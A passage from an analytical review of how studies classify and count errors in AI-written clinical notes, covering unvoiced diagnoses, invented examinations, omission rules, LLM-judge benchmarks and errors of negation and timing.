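| Paraphrase | The burning "goes up into my chest" | The pain radiates retrosternally (behind the breastbone) | No |
| Generic for brand name | The patient takes Zestril | Current medications include lisinopril | No |
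| Diagnosis nobody voiced | Burning after meals and at night; nobody mentions reflux disease | "Gastroesophageal reflux disease (GERD)" | Yes, if the note gives it as the doctor's conclusion |
| Stock phrase | No remark on how the patient looks | "Alert, in no acute distress" | Yes, though it is probably true |
| Examination by telephone | The clinician cannot examine the patient | An examination section describes the rash | Yes |

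The paraphrase and the drug name require only general knowledge. Zestril is a brand of lisinopril regardless of who takes it, so the note adds no information about this man.

Some statements look like paraphrases but add information. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so the figure is right only if he averaged a pack a day, and nobody asked him how much he smoked.

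"In no acute distress" is a claim about how a particular patient looked. It is a safe guess, because most people who walk into a clinic are not in acute distress, and the doctor can confirm it from memory when signing. But a model that writes the phrase by habit will also write it for the occasional patient who was visibly in distress. Vachhani and colleagues accept such phrases if the vital signs are normal. Their printed transcript contains no vital signs, yet their model accepted the phrase, citing normal vital signs.

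The diagnosis is harder, because it may well be what the doctor was thinking.

### The case for accepting inference

Vachhani and colleagues, researchers at the clinical documentation company Augnito, argue that a note interprets a consultation and that a checker looking for explicit wording will treat ordinary clinical reasoning as error. Besides unfair scores, they worry that developers who tune a model against such a checker may teach it to leave out the diagnosis, producing a note that matches the transcript but is less useful to the next doctor. The group sorts statements into tiers.

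| Tier | Kind of statement | Their example (source; note) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache"; headache | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | Pain after every meal; postprandial pain | Supported |
| 2b | Brand and generic name | Glucophage; metformin | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning upper-abdominal pain and antacid use; likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
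| 4 | Speculated overreach | No family history; family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | Patient denies alcohol; an alcohol-related entry | Hallucinated |

Tier 4 is for statements with no basis in the source, but its example is a contradiction, since the patient denied any family history. The important border is between tiers 3 and 4, where a reviewer has to decide whether a guess is good enough to count as support.

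To measure how much this matters, the Augnito team used 100 anonymised transcripts from cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties. A language model wrote the notes, and a model acting as judge checked their claims. Under literal instructions, the judge had to mark as hallucinated anything not directly stated in the conversation. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2%, apparently as a share of the claims in each note. The rate was 9.1% when the instructions accepted any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

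The literal judge made some silly mistakes, such as rejecting "nausea without emesis" because the word "emesis" was missing, although the patient had said that he had some nausea and no vomiting. No clinician would count that as a hallucination. The experiment is good evidence that such literal checking produces a meaningless hallucination rate, so anyone who reads a rate from an automated checker should find out whether the checker worked this way.

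But strict reviewing can allow for rewording and inference. The strict instruction in Fox and colleagues' census told the reviewing models to excuse paraphrase, synonyms, normal documentation conventions and justified clinical inference, and 181 additions still remained. Accepting reasonable inference therefore doesn't eliminate fabrication, and reviewers still have to decide which inferences are reasonable.

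### Weaknesses of the Augnito experiment

The two sets of instructions differed in much more than how they treated inference. The team gave the inference-aware judge a retrieval system that looked up each claim in medical terminologies and drug references. They also added a rule that brand and generic names are always equivalent, and told the judge to look for support in all parts of the consultation. The judge had to follow a fixed order of steps in which hallucination was the "verdict of last resort". It first looked for a direct mention or synonym, then checked whether the claim could be a reasonable inference or a standard summary, and flagged the claim only if every check failed. This order will lower the measured hallucination rate on almost any set of notes.

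Because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the 26-point fall came from accepting inference. In the paper's worked comparison, ten claims move from hallucinated to supported. Four are medical translations and one is a brand name, so only half involve substantive inference. These claims were selected from a single transcript, so they can't establish the proportions for all 100, but a good part of the fall may have come from synonyms that were never in dispute.

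The match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper reports only averages. Two reviewers can each flag about a tenth of the claims but flag almost entirely different ones. The paper does not give the number of annotators, their instructions or how often they agreed, and its acknowledgements credit one doctor with manually verifying the notes. If the annotators were told to accept inference, the close match would be unsurprising.

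Vachhani and colleagues state that their approach stays strict about real fabrications, because both judges rejected a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither statement appears in the printed note, but the note contains other unsupported details, including the fifteen pack-years and an age of 54 that nobody mentions in the conversation. The age could have come from the chart, but the team defines the source as the transcript. The worked comparison leaves out both details, so it doesn't show whether the more lenient judge would have caught them.

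One of the paper's rules also conflicts with its examples. The inference-aware judge must reject any procedure or test that the source does not mention, yet the paper lists an HbA1c order for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes among the literal judge's false alarms. Ordering the test would be sensible, but if the doctor did not order it, a note that includes the order in its plan is wrong, and a colleague might wait for the result.

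Augnito has a commercial reason to prefer the lower figure, but even 9.1% is not small. If this is a percentage of claims, about one claim in eleven was a hallucination under rules that decided nearly every doubtful case in the model's favor.

### A diagnosis the clinician did not give

The doctor's plan is the best argument for accepting the unvoiced diagnosis. The doctor stopped the ibuprofen, prescribed a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid) and ordered a test for *H. pylori*, so the doctor was fairly obviously considering an ulcer. A note with this plan and no assessment would look odd, and a later reader would have to work out the reasoning.

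However, the assessment section records what the clinician concluded, not a good guess at it. This doctor may have deliberately waited for the test results before naming a diagnosis. The tier table has "likely peptic ulcer disease", but the assessment in the printed note omits "likely". Someone reading the record a year later would take the diagnosis as established.

The note's two new diagnoses also have unequal support. The doctor mentioned ulcers as a possibility when explaining the test, so recording them as fact is a status error. No one mentioned reflux disease, and nothing in the plan depends on it, since the same drug would treat an ulcer. The symptoms fit reflux, but entering it as a diagnosis is a fabrication under the definition at the start of this section. "Symptoms also suggest reflux; not discussed" would be acceptable because it makes no claim about what the doctor decided.

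Under this reading, a reasonable inference can count as support for a suggestion but not for a decision. One such suggestion is the note's advice to consider a referral to a stomach specialist if symptoms persist. Vachhani and colleagues accept this advice because it follows clinical guidelines, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. If the doctor reads the draft and agrees, the signed note will be accurate, but the advice in the draft still came from the software.

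According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes. A product that routinely fills in unstated diagnoses could therefore count as a medical device, even if its guesses are accurate.

Vachhani and colleagues also assume that clinicians readily accept inference and that the model judges are pedantic. The census gives some reason to doubt this. The reviewing models had excused some of the 13 rejected errors as normal documentation convention, but the two clinicians who saw them judged every one genuine. This is the opposite of what the Augnito argument predicts, although the sample is small and clinicians may tend to agree with any error that a study shows them.

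### Examinations that nobody performed

Even a lenient reviewer should reject a physical examination in the note of a telephone call, because the clinician could not have performed one. The census contains 42 findings of history written up as an examination, from 10 consultations, which Fox and colleagues estimate amount to about 13 distinct errors. All 42 findings received the most serious grade, critical.

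The transcript of each of the 10 consultations shows that no examination took place. Fox and colleagues had no reliable way to identify the other remote consultations in their collection, so they don't know how often a scribe handled one correctly and can't calculate a rate from this count.

These errors are easy to miss because the symptom itself, such as the rash in the telephone call, is usually real. The examination is invented, and it is mostly implied by the heading. Listing a red rash under "objective" instead of "subjective" presents the patient's report as a clinician's finding, which another doctor will give more weight.

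The Augnito rules could let such an error through because they count a claim as supported if there is evidence for it anywhere in the consultation, whichever section of the note the claim appears in. That is sensible for the team's example, a penicillin allergy, which is the same fact under any heading. But listing a finding under an examination heading also implies that an examination took place. The rules do reject procedures that the source never mentions, so a judge might catch the error, but only if it treated the heading as a claim that a procedure took place.

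The same thing happens with measurements. In another census example, a patient reported a temperature taken at home, and the note listed it among the vital signs as if the clinic had measured it. The scribe also changed 37°C to an impossible 13.7°C. A correct 37°C would have attracted no attention, but the note would still have misreported the reading's source.

Scribes can invent other clinical acts. In one consultation the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the patient received this advice during the visit. The census groups this case with recorded negative answers to questions nobody asked. Such entries can matter when someone later wants to know whether the patient received a warning.

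Even the models that checked the census had trouble identifying findings with no examination behind them. The search for such findings produced 225 suspected errors, of which the reviewers upheld 18 (8%), compared with 25% of the suspected errors from the search for fabricated content. Some of the 225 may have come from face-to-face visits, where a clinician can examine a patient without describing it aloud. The transcript then can't show whether the examination took place, so a strict reviewer has to reject the suspected error.

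### Doctors' own summaries under the same rule

If every statement missing from the source counts as an error, human writing will also contain many errors. Hegselmann and colleagues showed this in 2024 with discharge summaries from MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. Two final-year medical students checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients against one section of the chart, the account of the hospital stay. Each student separately marked every unsupported or contradicted passage, and the two then discussed their differences and agreed on a final version.

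The students found 286 such passages, nearly three per summary. Only 15 were labelled contradictions. The other 271 were unsupported. Most often, the unsupported wording fitted no narrower label; the next most common categories were conditions and times. The students also marked 100 summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now long out of date, and found 114 such passages.

Hegselmann and colleagues state that unsupported passages in doctors' summaries usually should not count as errors. A doctor might know something that nobody documented, that is in another part of the chart, or that changed just before the patient went home. The researchers used a single section of each chart to spare the annotators from reading the whole chart, and they acknowledge that this probably inflated the count for doctors. The counts therefore don't show that doctors made things up more often than the models.

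Their protocol allowed simplifications, such as "low white cell count" for neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white cell), and obvious consequences, such as pain after severe trauma. The summaries still averaged 2.86 marked passages each. The two students had agreed on only about half of these passages before their discussion.

In one of the study's examples, which uses an invented patient, the chart section has a suggestion to increase the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, after discharge. A version of Llama 2 trained on 100 of the doctors' summaries wrote that the patient should increase it to 1000 mg twice a day. A doctor could have known the new dose from a conversation on the ward, but the model had only the chart section, so it must have made the dose up.

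Training on such summaries probably encourages the habit. When the researchers removed the unsupported passages from the 100 training examples, Llama 2's average fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The model had apparently learned from the doctors' summaries to include details from other sources, even though it had no access to any.

According to Fox and colleagues, the study with specialists' "Gold notes" reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. Those specialists had only the recordings and transcripts, so unwritten knowledge cannot explain their 20%. It must come from real slips, ordinary clinical inference or raters who were too strict, and a yes-or-no question about hallucination cannot distinguish between these.

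### Additions that a patient needs

A document for patients needs some content that is not in its source. A patient who reads that a tumour has a certain mutation needs to know what a mutation is and why it matters for treatment, and the specialists' report will not include that explanation. Counting every addition as a hallucination therefore gives the most helpful version the worst score.

In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they had models rewrite molecular tumour board reports in plain German at a German university hospital. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who use the genetic findings from a patient's cancer to recommend treatment. Existing error schemes treated anything beyond the source as an error, so the researchers rejected them and built one that separates facts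 about the patient (internal) from general medical background (external).

| Error type | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | A wrong diagnosis or treatment recommendation | A wrong definition of a biomarker |
| Omission | A missing detail about the patient | A missing explanation that the reader needs |
| Noise | Redundant detail from the report | Unrelated medical information |

A fourth type covers grammar and style. A correct and useful explanation fits none of these types, so it isn't an error. The scheme still checks additions, since background can be false or irrelevant. Leaving out background can also be an error, which no scheme that compares the text only with the source could detect.

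Seven cancer specialists used the scheme on 50 reports rewritten by Llama 3.3, with two specialists reviewing each report. The model had rewritten the reports for 25 cases twice, once from plain instructions and once from a prompt that also contained an expert's examples. Of the errors of fact, omission or noise, 8 of 68 concerned background with plain instructions, compared with 41 of 112 with the examples. At least one error could harm the patient in 5 of the 25 reports from plain instructions and 10 of the 25 from the prompt with examples. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the specialists' comments suggest a cause. In six reports, the model had copied content from the examples, including a drug unsuitable for the patient and clinical trials unrelated to the case.

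A copied drug recommendation is also an addition, so a scheme's definition of permitted additions matters. The natural rule is that a general statement only has to be true and relevant, while a statement about the patient needs support in the source. Hegselmann and colleagues used nearly the same rule. Their annotators accepted "Please take your medications as prescribed" without support in the chart because the advice applies to anyone, but they flagged a collarbone fracture that the chart did not support.

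Their protocol also shows where the rule is hard to apply. If the chart mentions an EEG (a recording of brain activity), the summary may add that neurology evaluated it, since neurologists normally do. It may not name the "Neuro Epilepsy Service", because that is a particular department. The protocol also allows a summary to tell a patient with a new drug-coated stent that they will receive two blood-thinning drugs, because any doctor would know this. That is the usual treatment, but a patient at high risk of bleeding might get something else, so a reviewer who follows the rule strictly would want to see this patient's treatment in the chart.

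A study of patient-facing text would do better to count permitted additions separately than to leave them unmarked. Readers could then see how much of the text came from outside the source, and a second reviewer could check whether the additions were true. In an earlier trial by Pakull and colleagues, a model acting as judge could not reliably tell safe simplifications from factual errors, so for now the second reviewer probably has to be a clinician.

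## Omission and what a note is required to contain

A reviewer can check a suspected fabrication by comparing one sentence with the source, but judging a suspected omission also requires a rule about what the note should contain. Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, contrasts summaries with translations. A translation should include everything in the original, so any omission is an error, whereas a summary can omit unimportant material, which can make it more useful. Differences between rules are probably one reason omissions make up 54% to 86% of the errors in published human audits but only 23% in the census by Fox and colleagues.

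What a note must contain depends on what it is for. Reiter's example is a patient who tells the doctor that he feels hot all the time, which the next doctor needs to know to avoid a misdiagnosis. A reader's comment under Reiter's post adds billing and legal evidence as uses. Many health systems treat an undocumented service as not performed, so a clinic can lose payment because of an omission. In a malpractice case, missing documentation can reverse the burden of proof. A note can therefore contain enough for the next doctor but too little for billing. Researchers have mostly written their rules for the next doctor.

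### Four rules applied to one short note

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, a method for scoring omissions, print a case that works well as a test. Stephanie, a simulated patient from ACI-Bench, is 49, has congestive heart failure and has felt tired and dizzy for a couple of months. GPT-4 summarised her history and left out five facts:

- her haemoglobin is low
- her heart function is slightly reduced
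- she has no shortness of breath and no trouble lying flat at night
- she went to Vermont to explore the mountains
- she ate two cheeseburgers at McDonald's on the trip

A doctor might write a shorter version that includes the haemoglobin, heart function and breathing, and otherwise mentions only that she ate too much salt while travelling. Most doctors would find it adequate. The table shows how it would probably fare under four rules.

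| Rule | Who decides what belongs in the note | Stephanie's short note |
|---|---|---|
| Every clinically relevant transcript sentence | The reviewer, sentence by sentence | Probably no omissions |
| A checklist of required elements | The author of the checklist | No omissions, unless the list asks for details of her diet |
| A fact sheet drawn from the transcript | The person or model that extracts the facts | Two omissions: Vermont and the cheeseburgers |
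| The reviewer's own sense of importance | The reviewer | Usually no omissions, but reviewers will differ |

CREOLA's count of 1,712 omitted sentences comes from the sentence rule. Each doctor has to interpret "clinically relevant", so the rule leaves nearly as much to personal judgement as having no rule. It does require the reviewer to go through the whole transcript, which makes them less likely to forget something. But it can inflate the count, since a symptom the patient mentions in three sentences may count as three omissions.

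A checklist of what a note must contain settles most disagreements before anyone sees the note. According to Fox and colleagues, the PriMock57 team proposed consultation checklists in 2022 because their expert evaluators disagreed substantially. In a 2024 study by Kernberg and colleagues, two clinical experts scored notes against a list of key elements taken from the transcript and the case outline. Such lists work well for simulated cases, where the person who wrote the case knows what matters. For real visits, someone has to write a new list for each consultation, so the scoring depends on that person's judgement of what matters instead of the reviewer's.

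A reference note can also serve as the checklist. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) had annotators list the individual facts in a generated note and in a human-written reference. Their omission rate is the number of omitted facts divided by the number of facts in the reference. The cheeseburgers missing from Stephanie's short note would not count as an omission if the reference also left them out.

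The fact sheet is the strictest standard for a short note because it starts from everything the transcript establishes. Schumacher and colleagues make it stricter by also counting a fact as omitted when the summary loses part of it, such as when the patient has severe pain and the summary mentions only pain. In one example, Ben Abacha and colleagues classify a similar loss of detail, "back pain" in place of "lower back pain", as an incorrect phrase, which is closer to a distortion.

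The share of notes judged incomplete depends heavily on the length of the list of facts they are checked against. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues ran automated checkers on 112 notes that they had verified against their own fact sheets and treated as complete. A checker with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of them as incomplete. Another used about 38 facts that a model had reviewed and graded for severity. It flagged 2.7% of the notes when only missing critical facts counted, and 35.7% when less serious "supporting" facts counted too. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that even their shorter sheets include more than a clinician would write, and that a concise note can justifiably omit some of it.

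Taylor and colleagues' four-question form relies on the reviewer's own sense of importance. This rule suits short notes best but is the hardest to reproduce. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the severity of the same details without a written rubric, the models agreed at 0.18 on a similar scale. Agreement rose to 0.66 with a rubric, but Fox and colleagues also changed the pair of models and the set of details.

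A fact sheet with grades assigned in advance is probably the best compromise. The study can then count only omissions above a stated grade, and a reader who disagrees with the threshold can see how a different one would change the count.

### Weighting a missing fact by its effect on the diagnosis

A plain count treats the cheeseburgers and the low haemoglobin alike. Schumacher and colleagues instead weight each missing fact by how much it bears on the possible diagnoses. GPT-4 carries out the steps:

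1. It reads the conversation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses.
2. It separately lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that the summary omits.
3. It grades each fact as critical, important or other, with penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.1.
4. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that support or refute it, and then subdivides these groups by the bodily mechanism the facts point to. A fact in a subgroup of *n* facts has a uniqueness penalty of 1/*n*.
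5. The final penalty for an omitted fact is the largest of its penalties, and the summary's score is the sum over all omitted facts.

The uniqueness penalty is higher for omitting evidence that nothing else in the summary would replace. Pain and swelling over a bursa (a small cushion of fluid near a joint) both suggest inflammation, so each has a penalty of 1/2, and a doctor who reads about only one can still suspect inflammation. If eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that supports a *Listeria* infection, its penalty is 1, the same as for a critical fact, even if *Listeria* is unlikely. The reasoning is that doctors should see the evidence for rare diagnoses too. But a summary then has to include every odd detail that is the only support for one of ten diagnoses, which makes it less concise.

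In Stephanie's case, the printed penalties are 1 for omitting the haemoglobin, 0.5 for the heart function and 0.1 for each of the other three facts. GPT-4's summary therefore has a total penalty of 1.8 and the imagined short note 0.2. These totals reflect their quality much better than the raw counts of five omissions and two.

But the 0.1 for her breathing looks too low. She has heart failure, swollen legs and a salty diet, and a doctor would ask about breathlessness when lying flat because it helps show whether the heart failure is getting worse. The grade may be low because the method looks for explanations of new symptoms, while this fact matters for managing a disease she already has. A weighting based on diagnosis suits the history section, which is all that Schumacher and colleagues score, but it would be a poor guide to how much it matters if a note omits a follow-up date or an instruction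 to stay off work.

Three doctors checked the method on 330 facts from 60 conversations, and Schumacher and colleagues report that the doctors broadly agreed with it. Each doctor reviewed a different 20 conversations, so agreement between the doctors can't be measured from this check.

### A penicillin allergy recorded only in the plan

Suppose a note mentions a patient's penicillin allergy only in the plan, as the reason for choosing another antibiotic, and leaves the allergy list empty. This is an omission only if the rule for what a note must contain requires the allergy to be in the list.

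Ben Abacha and colleagues used two methods that give different answers. One compares written-out facts regardless of their location, so the allergy counts as present. In the other, annotators highlight wrong phrases in the note and mark where missing information should go, which here is the empty allergy list. Pairs of annotators using this second method reached an average agreement of 0.80 out of 1 across omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies, with partly overlapping highlights counted as matches. Trained annotators, at least, can therefore apply a rule about location fairly consistently.

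MED-OMIT also counts the allergy as omitted, since allergies belong in the history section and the method does not look at the plan. It gives its heaviest penalty for leaving Stephanie's haemoglobin out of the history, but in a full SOAP note a test result belongs under objective. Applying the method unchanged to a complete note would therefore penalise a result that was in the right place. According to Fox and colleagues, a 2025 checklist by Zhou and colleagues also covers one section at a time, so its developers dropped a question about completeness across sections.

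The reviewing models in the census took the opposite approach and accepted a restatement anywhere in the note. This is reasonable for a four-line note, which a doctor will read in full. In a long note, someone about to prescribe an antibiotic may check only the allergy list and take an empty list to mean the patient has no allergies.

The choice affects a large share of facts because notes repeat information. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in their repaired notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. In 61 test notes, they deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement. In 55 of these, the restatement was under a different heading.

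### Forty refused omissions

The census shows how often such rules decide whether a suspected omission is upheld. The search for missing facts produced 1,284 suspected omissions, of which the reviewing models upheld only 78 (6.1%). Either the scribes rarely left out anything important or the reviewers were rejecting real omissions. To find out which, Fox and colleagues had a model reread 40 of the rejected omissions alongside the full notes and classify the reason for each rejection.

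| Reason for the refusal | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The missing fact was not material | 17 | 42.5% |
| The fact was elsewhere in the note | 10 | 25.0% |
| A note of this kind did not need the fact | 9 | 22.5% |
| The reviewers were wrong to refuse | 3 | 7.5% |
| The transcript never contained the fact | 1 | 2.5% |

The reviewers corrected a mistake about the transcript in only one of the 40 refusals. They based 36 refusals on a judgement about what the note needed or where the fact could go. A panel with different rules could have read the same notes and transcripts correctly and still upheld many more omissions.

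Location alone could have a large effect. If a quarter of the 1,206 omissions were refused because the information was restated elsewhere, that would be about 300 cases, nearly four times the number upheld. This is a rough extrapolation, because the 40 cases were a stratified sample and some of the 300 would have been refused as unimportant anyway. The 95% confidence interval for the 25% is 14% to 40%, and an earlier pilot with 15 refusals found no such cases.

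The human check on the audit is weak. A physician on the team looked at ten of the 40 cases, judged eight refusals fair and abstained on the other two. The eight included all three refusals that the auditing model considered wrong, one of which concerned a missing metformin dose. Both abstentions were among the three cases where a fact was supposedly elsewhere in the note. The physician saw only part of the note in eight of the ten cases, so often couldn't have checked whether a fact was elsewhere. The 25% has almost no human validation as a result. The auditing model had also been one of the two main reviewers, so in many cases it was explaining a refusal it had voted for.

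In the blind samples, two clinicians judged 13 of the rejected errors to be genuine. These errors were of several kinds, and the reviewing models had rated all of them highly important, so they don't directly conflict with the audit. But they make it hard to conclude that the rejections were mostly right. The audit is better evidence of why reviewers reject omissions than of how often each reason applies.

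### Why automated checkers miss omissions

Many evaluations now use a model to find errors in a note, but researchers have concentrated on hallucinations. Reiter searched the 2025 papers of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission. Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues are among those who treat omissions as a separate problem. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* presents their dataset and detection method.

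The best measurement of the difficulty comes from a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes that Fox and colleagues released in August 2026. Each pair contains a verified note and a version with one planted error, which is a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it was asked once or eight times.

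Fox and colleagues measured how often the judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 0.50. The eight judge designs ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Their explanation is that the judge can check an added statement against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text to check, so the judge has to work out everything the note could have contained and notice what is absent.

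Some judges are also instructed to ignore omissions. The instructions for the judge that Fox and colleagues' company uses in its product included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help, but directly telling the judge to report omissions raised the share of notes with omissions that it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%. It wrongly flagged 12.1% of clean notes with either wording.

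The method performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The table compares results on single notes, without an error-free version of the same note for reference.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge told to check completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Judge told to check completeness, 0 to 10, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
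| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check the facts, with room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The list alone accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, a judge that received a fact list but still gave one overall score improved from 0.57 to 0.63 on omissions. A method that gave a separate verdict on each fact reached 0.79. One missing fact among dozens has little effect on a single overall score.

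The benchmark may favour methods that use fact lists, because Fox and colleagues built it from such lists, although a simpler fact-list method with different prompts did about as well. The eight judges were run without extended reasoning, and allowing it for one of them raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. No clinician outside the team has checked the omission labels. The basic gap between added and missing content still seems solid, since it also appeared with judges from a second model family.

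The methods were less precise on real scribe notes. The separate-steps method flagged 51.7% of the 87 census notes that had an upheld omission, but also 22.4% of the 174 notes that had no upheld error. Some of the 174 may contain omissions that the strict reviewers rejected, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower. Even so, an automated audit that finds few omissions is weak evidence that a scribe rarely leaves things out, particularly if the judge had no list of facts to check.

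### Whether misplaced text needs a class of its own

Neither of the two better methods reliably detected that a fact's main statement had been deleted when a full restatement remained elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such notes, the separate-steps method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that an allergy mentioned only in the plan, for example, would show up as misplaced, but they have not tested this.

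Without a class for misplaced text, a study has to count the penicillin case as an omission or ignore it, and both choices lose information. To correct misplaced text, the clinician only has to move or copy a line, rather than go back to the recording as for a true omission. The risk also differs, since a careful reader of the whole note would still find the allergy.

The main objection to treating misplaced text as an error is that headings vary between clinics, so text that seems misplaced at one may follow the normal layout at another. This may partly explain why the results depend so heavily on the reviewers. In the sample of suspected errors that Fox and colleagues reviewed twice, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the misplaced-text cases and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A rate of misplaced text is hard to interpret unless the study also states which section each fact had to go in.

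A narrow class for misplaced text would avoid much of this trouble. It could cover only information that readers expect in a dedicated place, such as allergies, current medicines and test results, and the study could specify those places before the review begins. It should also exclude irrelevant text, which the MedStar scheme groups with misplaced text. If the allergy list reads "no known allergies" while the plan mentions a penicillin allergy, the error is a false denial, not misplaced text.

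## Errors of negation, timing, certainty and value

Four kinds of error keep the topic of a statement but change its meaning. One is a false denial, and the others alter when something happened, whether it is certain or has been done, and how much of it there was. Fox and colleagues found all four in their census of scribe notes.

| What changes | Source | Note | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
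| Negation | The patient reports inflamed knees | The patient denies swelling and redness | Fabrication, such as a denial of something nobody asked about |
| Timing | The pain "started yesterday" | The pain began on August 9, 2026 | Fabrication, such as a year for an illness the patient could not date |
| Certainty | Reception will book an ECG (a heart tracing) if a slot is free | The ECG took place in clinic today | Fabrication, such as a test nobody mentioned |
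| Value | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Omission, since the "two" is missing |

Reviewers can usually tell a distortion from a fabrication by the correction it needs. They can correct a distortion from the source, for example by changing "denies" to "reports" or "took place" to "to be booked", but they can only delete a fabrication, because the source has no correct version of the statement.

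### Negation

Two of the three products generated the false denials of swelling or redness in the census. The denial about the knees is a clear example, because the examination also found swelling and redness. A later doctor who saw only the denial might think the inflammation was new.

A note may say "denies chest pain" when the doctor and patient never discussed the chest. The statement may well be true, and nothing in the transcript contradicts it, but it is still a fabrication because a reader will conclude that the doctor asked. In the note, it looks the same as a denial given in answer to a question, so the reviewer has to search the transcript for the question before choosing an error class.

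A case from England shows the opposite error, an absent finding recorded as present. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by the official patient watchdog Healthwatch England, quotes a patient who found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary. The patient, who works in healthcare, eventually got it corrected and was told it was a typo. Healthwatch England does not name the diagnosis, but press reports probably describe the same case. According to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a Guardian report, the test result was "null demyelination" and the scribe dropped "null". Demyelination is nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. Digital Trends adds that the result came from an MRI scan.

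"Typo" fairly describes the missing word but not the change in meaning. Classifying the error as an omission would have the same weakness, because an ordinary omission leaves the reader without a fact, whereas this patient read that they had a disease the scan had not found. Neither press report explains whether the software misheard "null" or dropped it while writing the summary. The case shows that such reversals reach patients but not how often, because Healthwatch England gathered its 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer.

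The Next Web treats the errors as slips of transcription and says that "nobody here was misled by a hallucinated fact". If "hallucinated" means invented, that fits the demyelination case but not another in the same article, in which the record showed a doctor telling a patient to continue Prozac. The doctor had neither prescribed the drug nor discussed it, so the advice was invented.

Some denials stay negative but rule out less than the original did. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026), Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, rewrite 63 outpatient notes in plainer language for patients. Nineteen psychiatrists at one German hospital had written the originals. In one note, the model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient "does not express any suicidal thoughts".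 Suicidality also includes intentions and behaviour, so a reader can no longer tell that the psychiatrist had ruled those out. The new wording also turns the psychiatrist's assessment into a report of what the patient said.

This is better recorded as an omission than as a flipped negative, because what remains in the note is true, even though the sentence looks complete. The same study includes a real reversal, in which a patient felt that she was sleeping but did not check the clock, and the rewritten note described her as sleeping but feeling that she wasn't.

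### Timing

In the full version of the "yesterday" example, the note describes the pain as "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". The 44 findings of this kind in the census amount to about 20 distinct errors, and 40 of the 44 come from one product.

Most of these dates would probably be right in a clinic. The test consultations were recordings and scripts, so the software counted back from the day the researchers ran them. A scribe used during a real visit can work out when "yesterday" was from the date of the visit. Including the date may also help a later reader, who might otherwise count back from the wrong day. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this, but they counted the dates as errors, whether or not the arithmetic was correct, because the notes presented them as stated facts.

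A fairer rule for clinical use would accept any date that follows from the patient's words and the date of the visit, at the precision the patient used. For a visit on August 10, "yesterday" would support August 9, but "a couple of weeks ago" would not support a particular day. A time of day such as "mid-morning" would need separate support.

The census lists invented years as a separate group, but the published example is weaker than that name suggests. A patient says "last December" and the note has December 2025. For a consultation run in the summer of 2026, that year can be worked out from the visit date, just as the date of "yesterday" can. It is an error because it conflicts with the age the patient gives. Fox and colleagues argue that the date of a visit cannot supply a year for an onset the patient left vague. That is a good reason to reject "2022" for an illness that began "a few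 years back", but "last December" is hardly vague.

Under the definitions used here, a year that conflicts with the patient's age is a distortion. The year "2022" is a fabricated detail because the source neither gives it nor rules it out. The census classes the whole group as wrong output.

An unclear recording can make it impossible to judge whether the timing in a note is correct. One note in the census gave a reason and a time for stopping a medicine, based on a passage marked as uncertain in the transcript. Both reviewing models upheld the finding that this was a fabrication. The physician on the team disagreed because the transcript was too unclear to prove the scribe wrong. This was the only upheld finding that the physician rejected.

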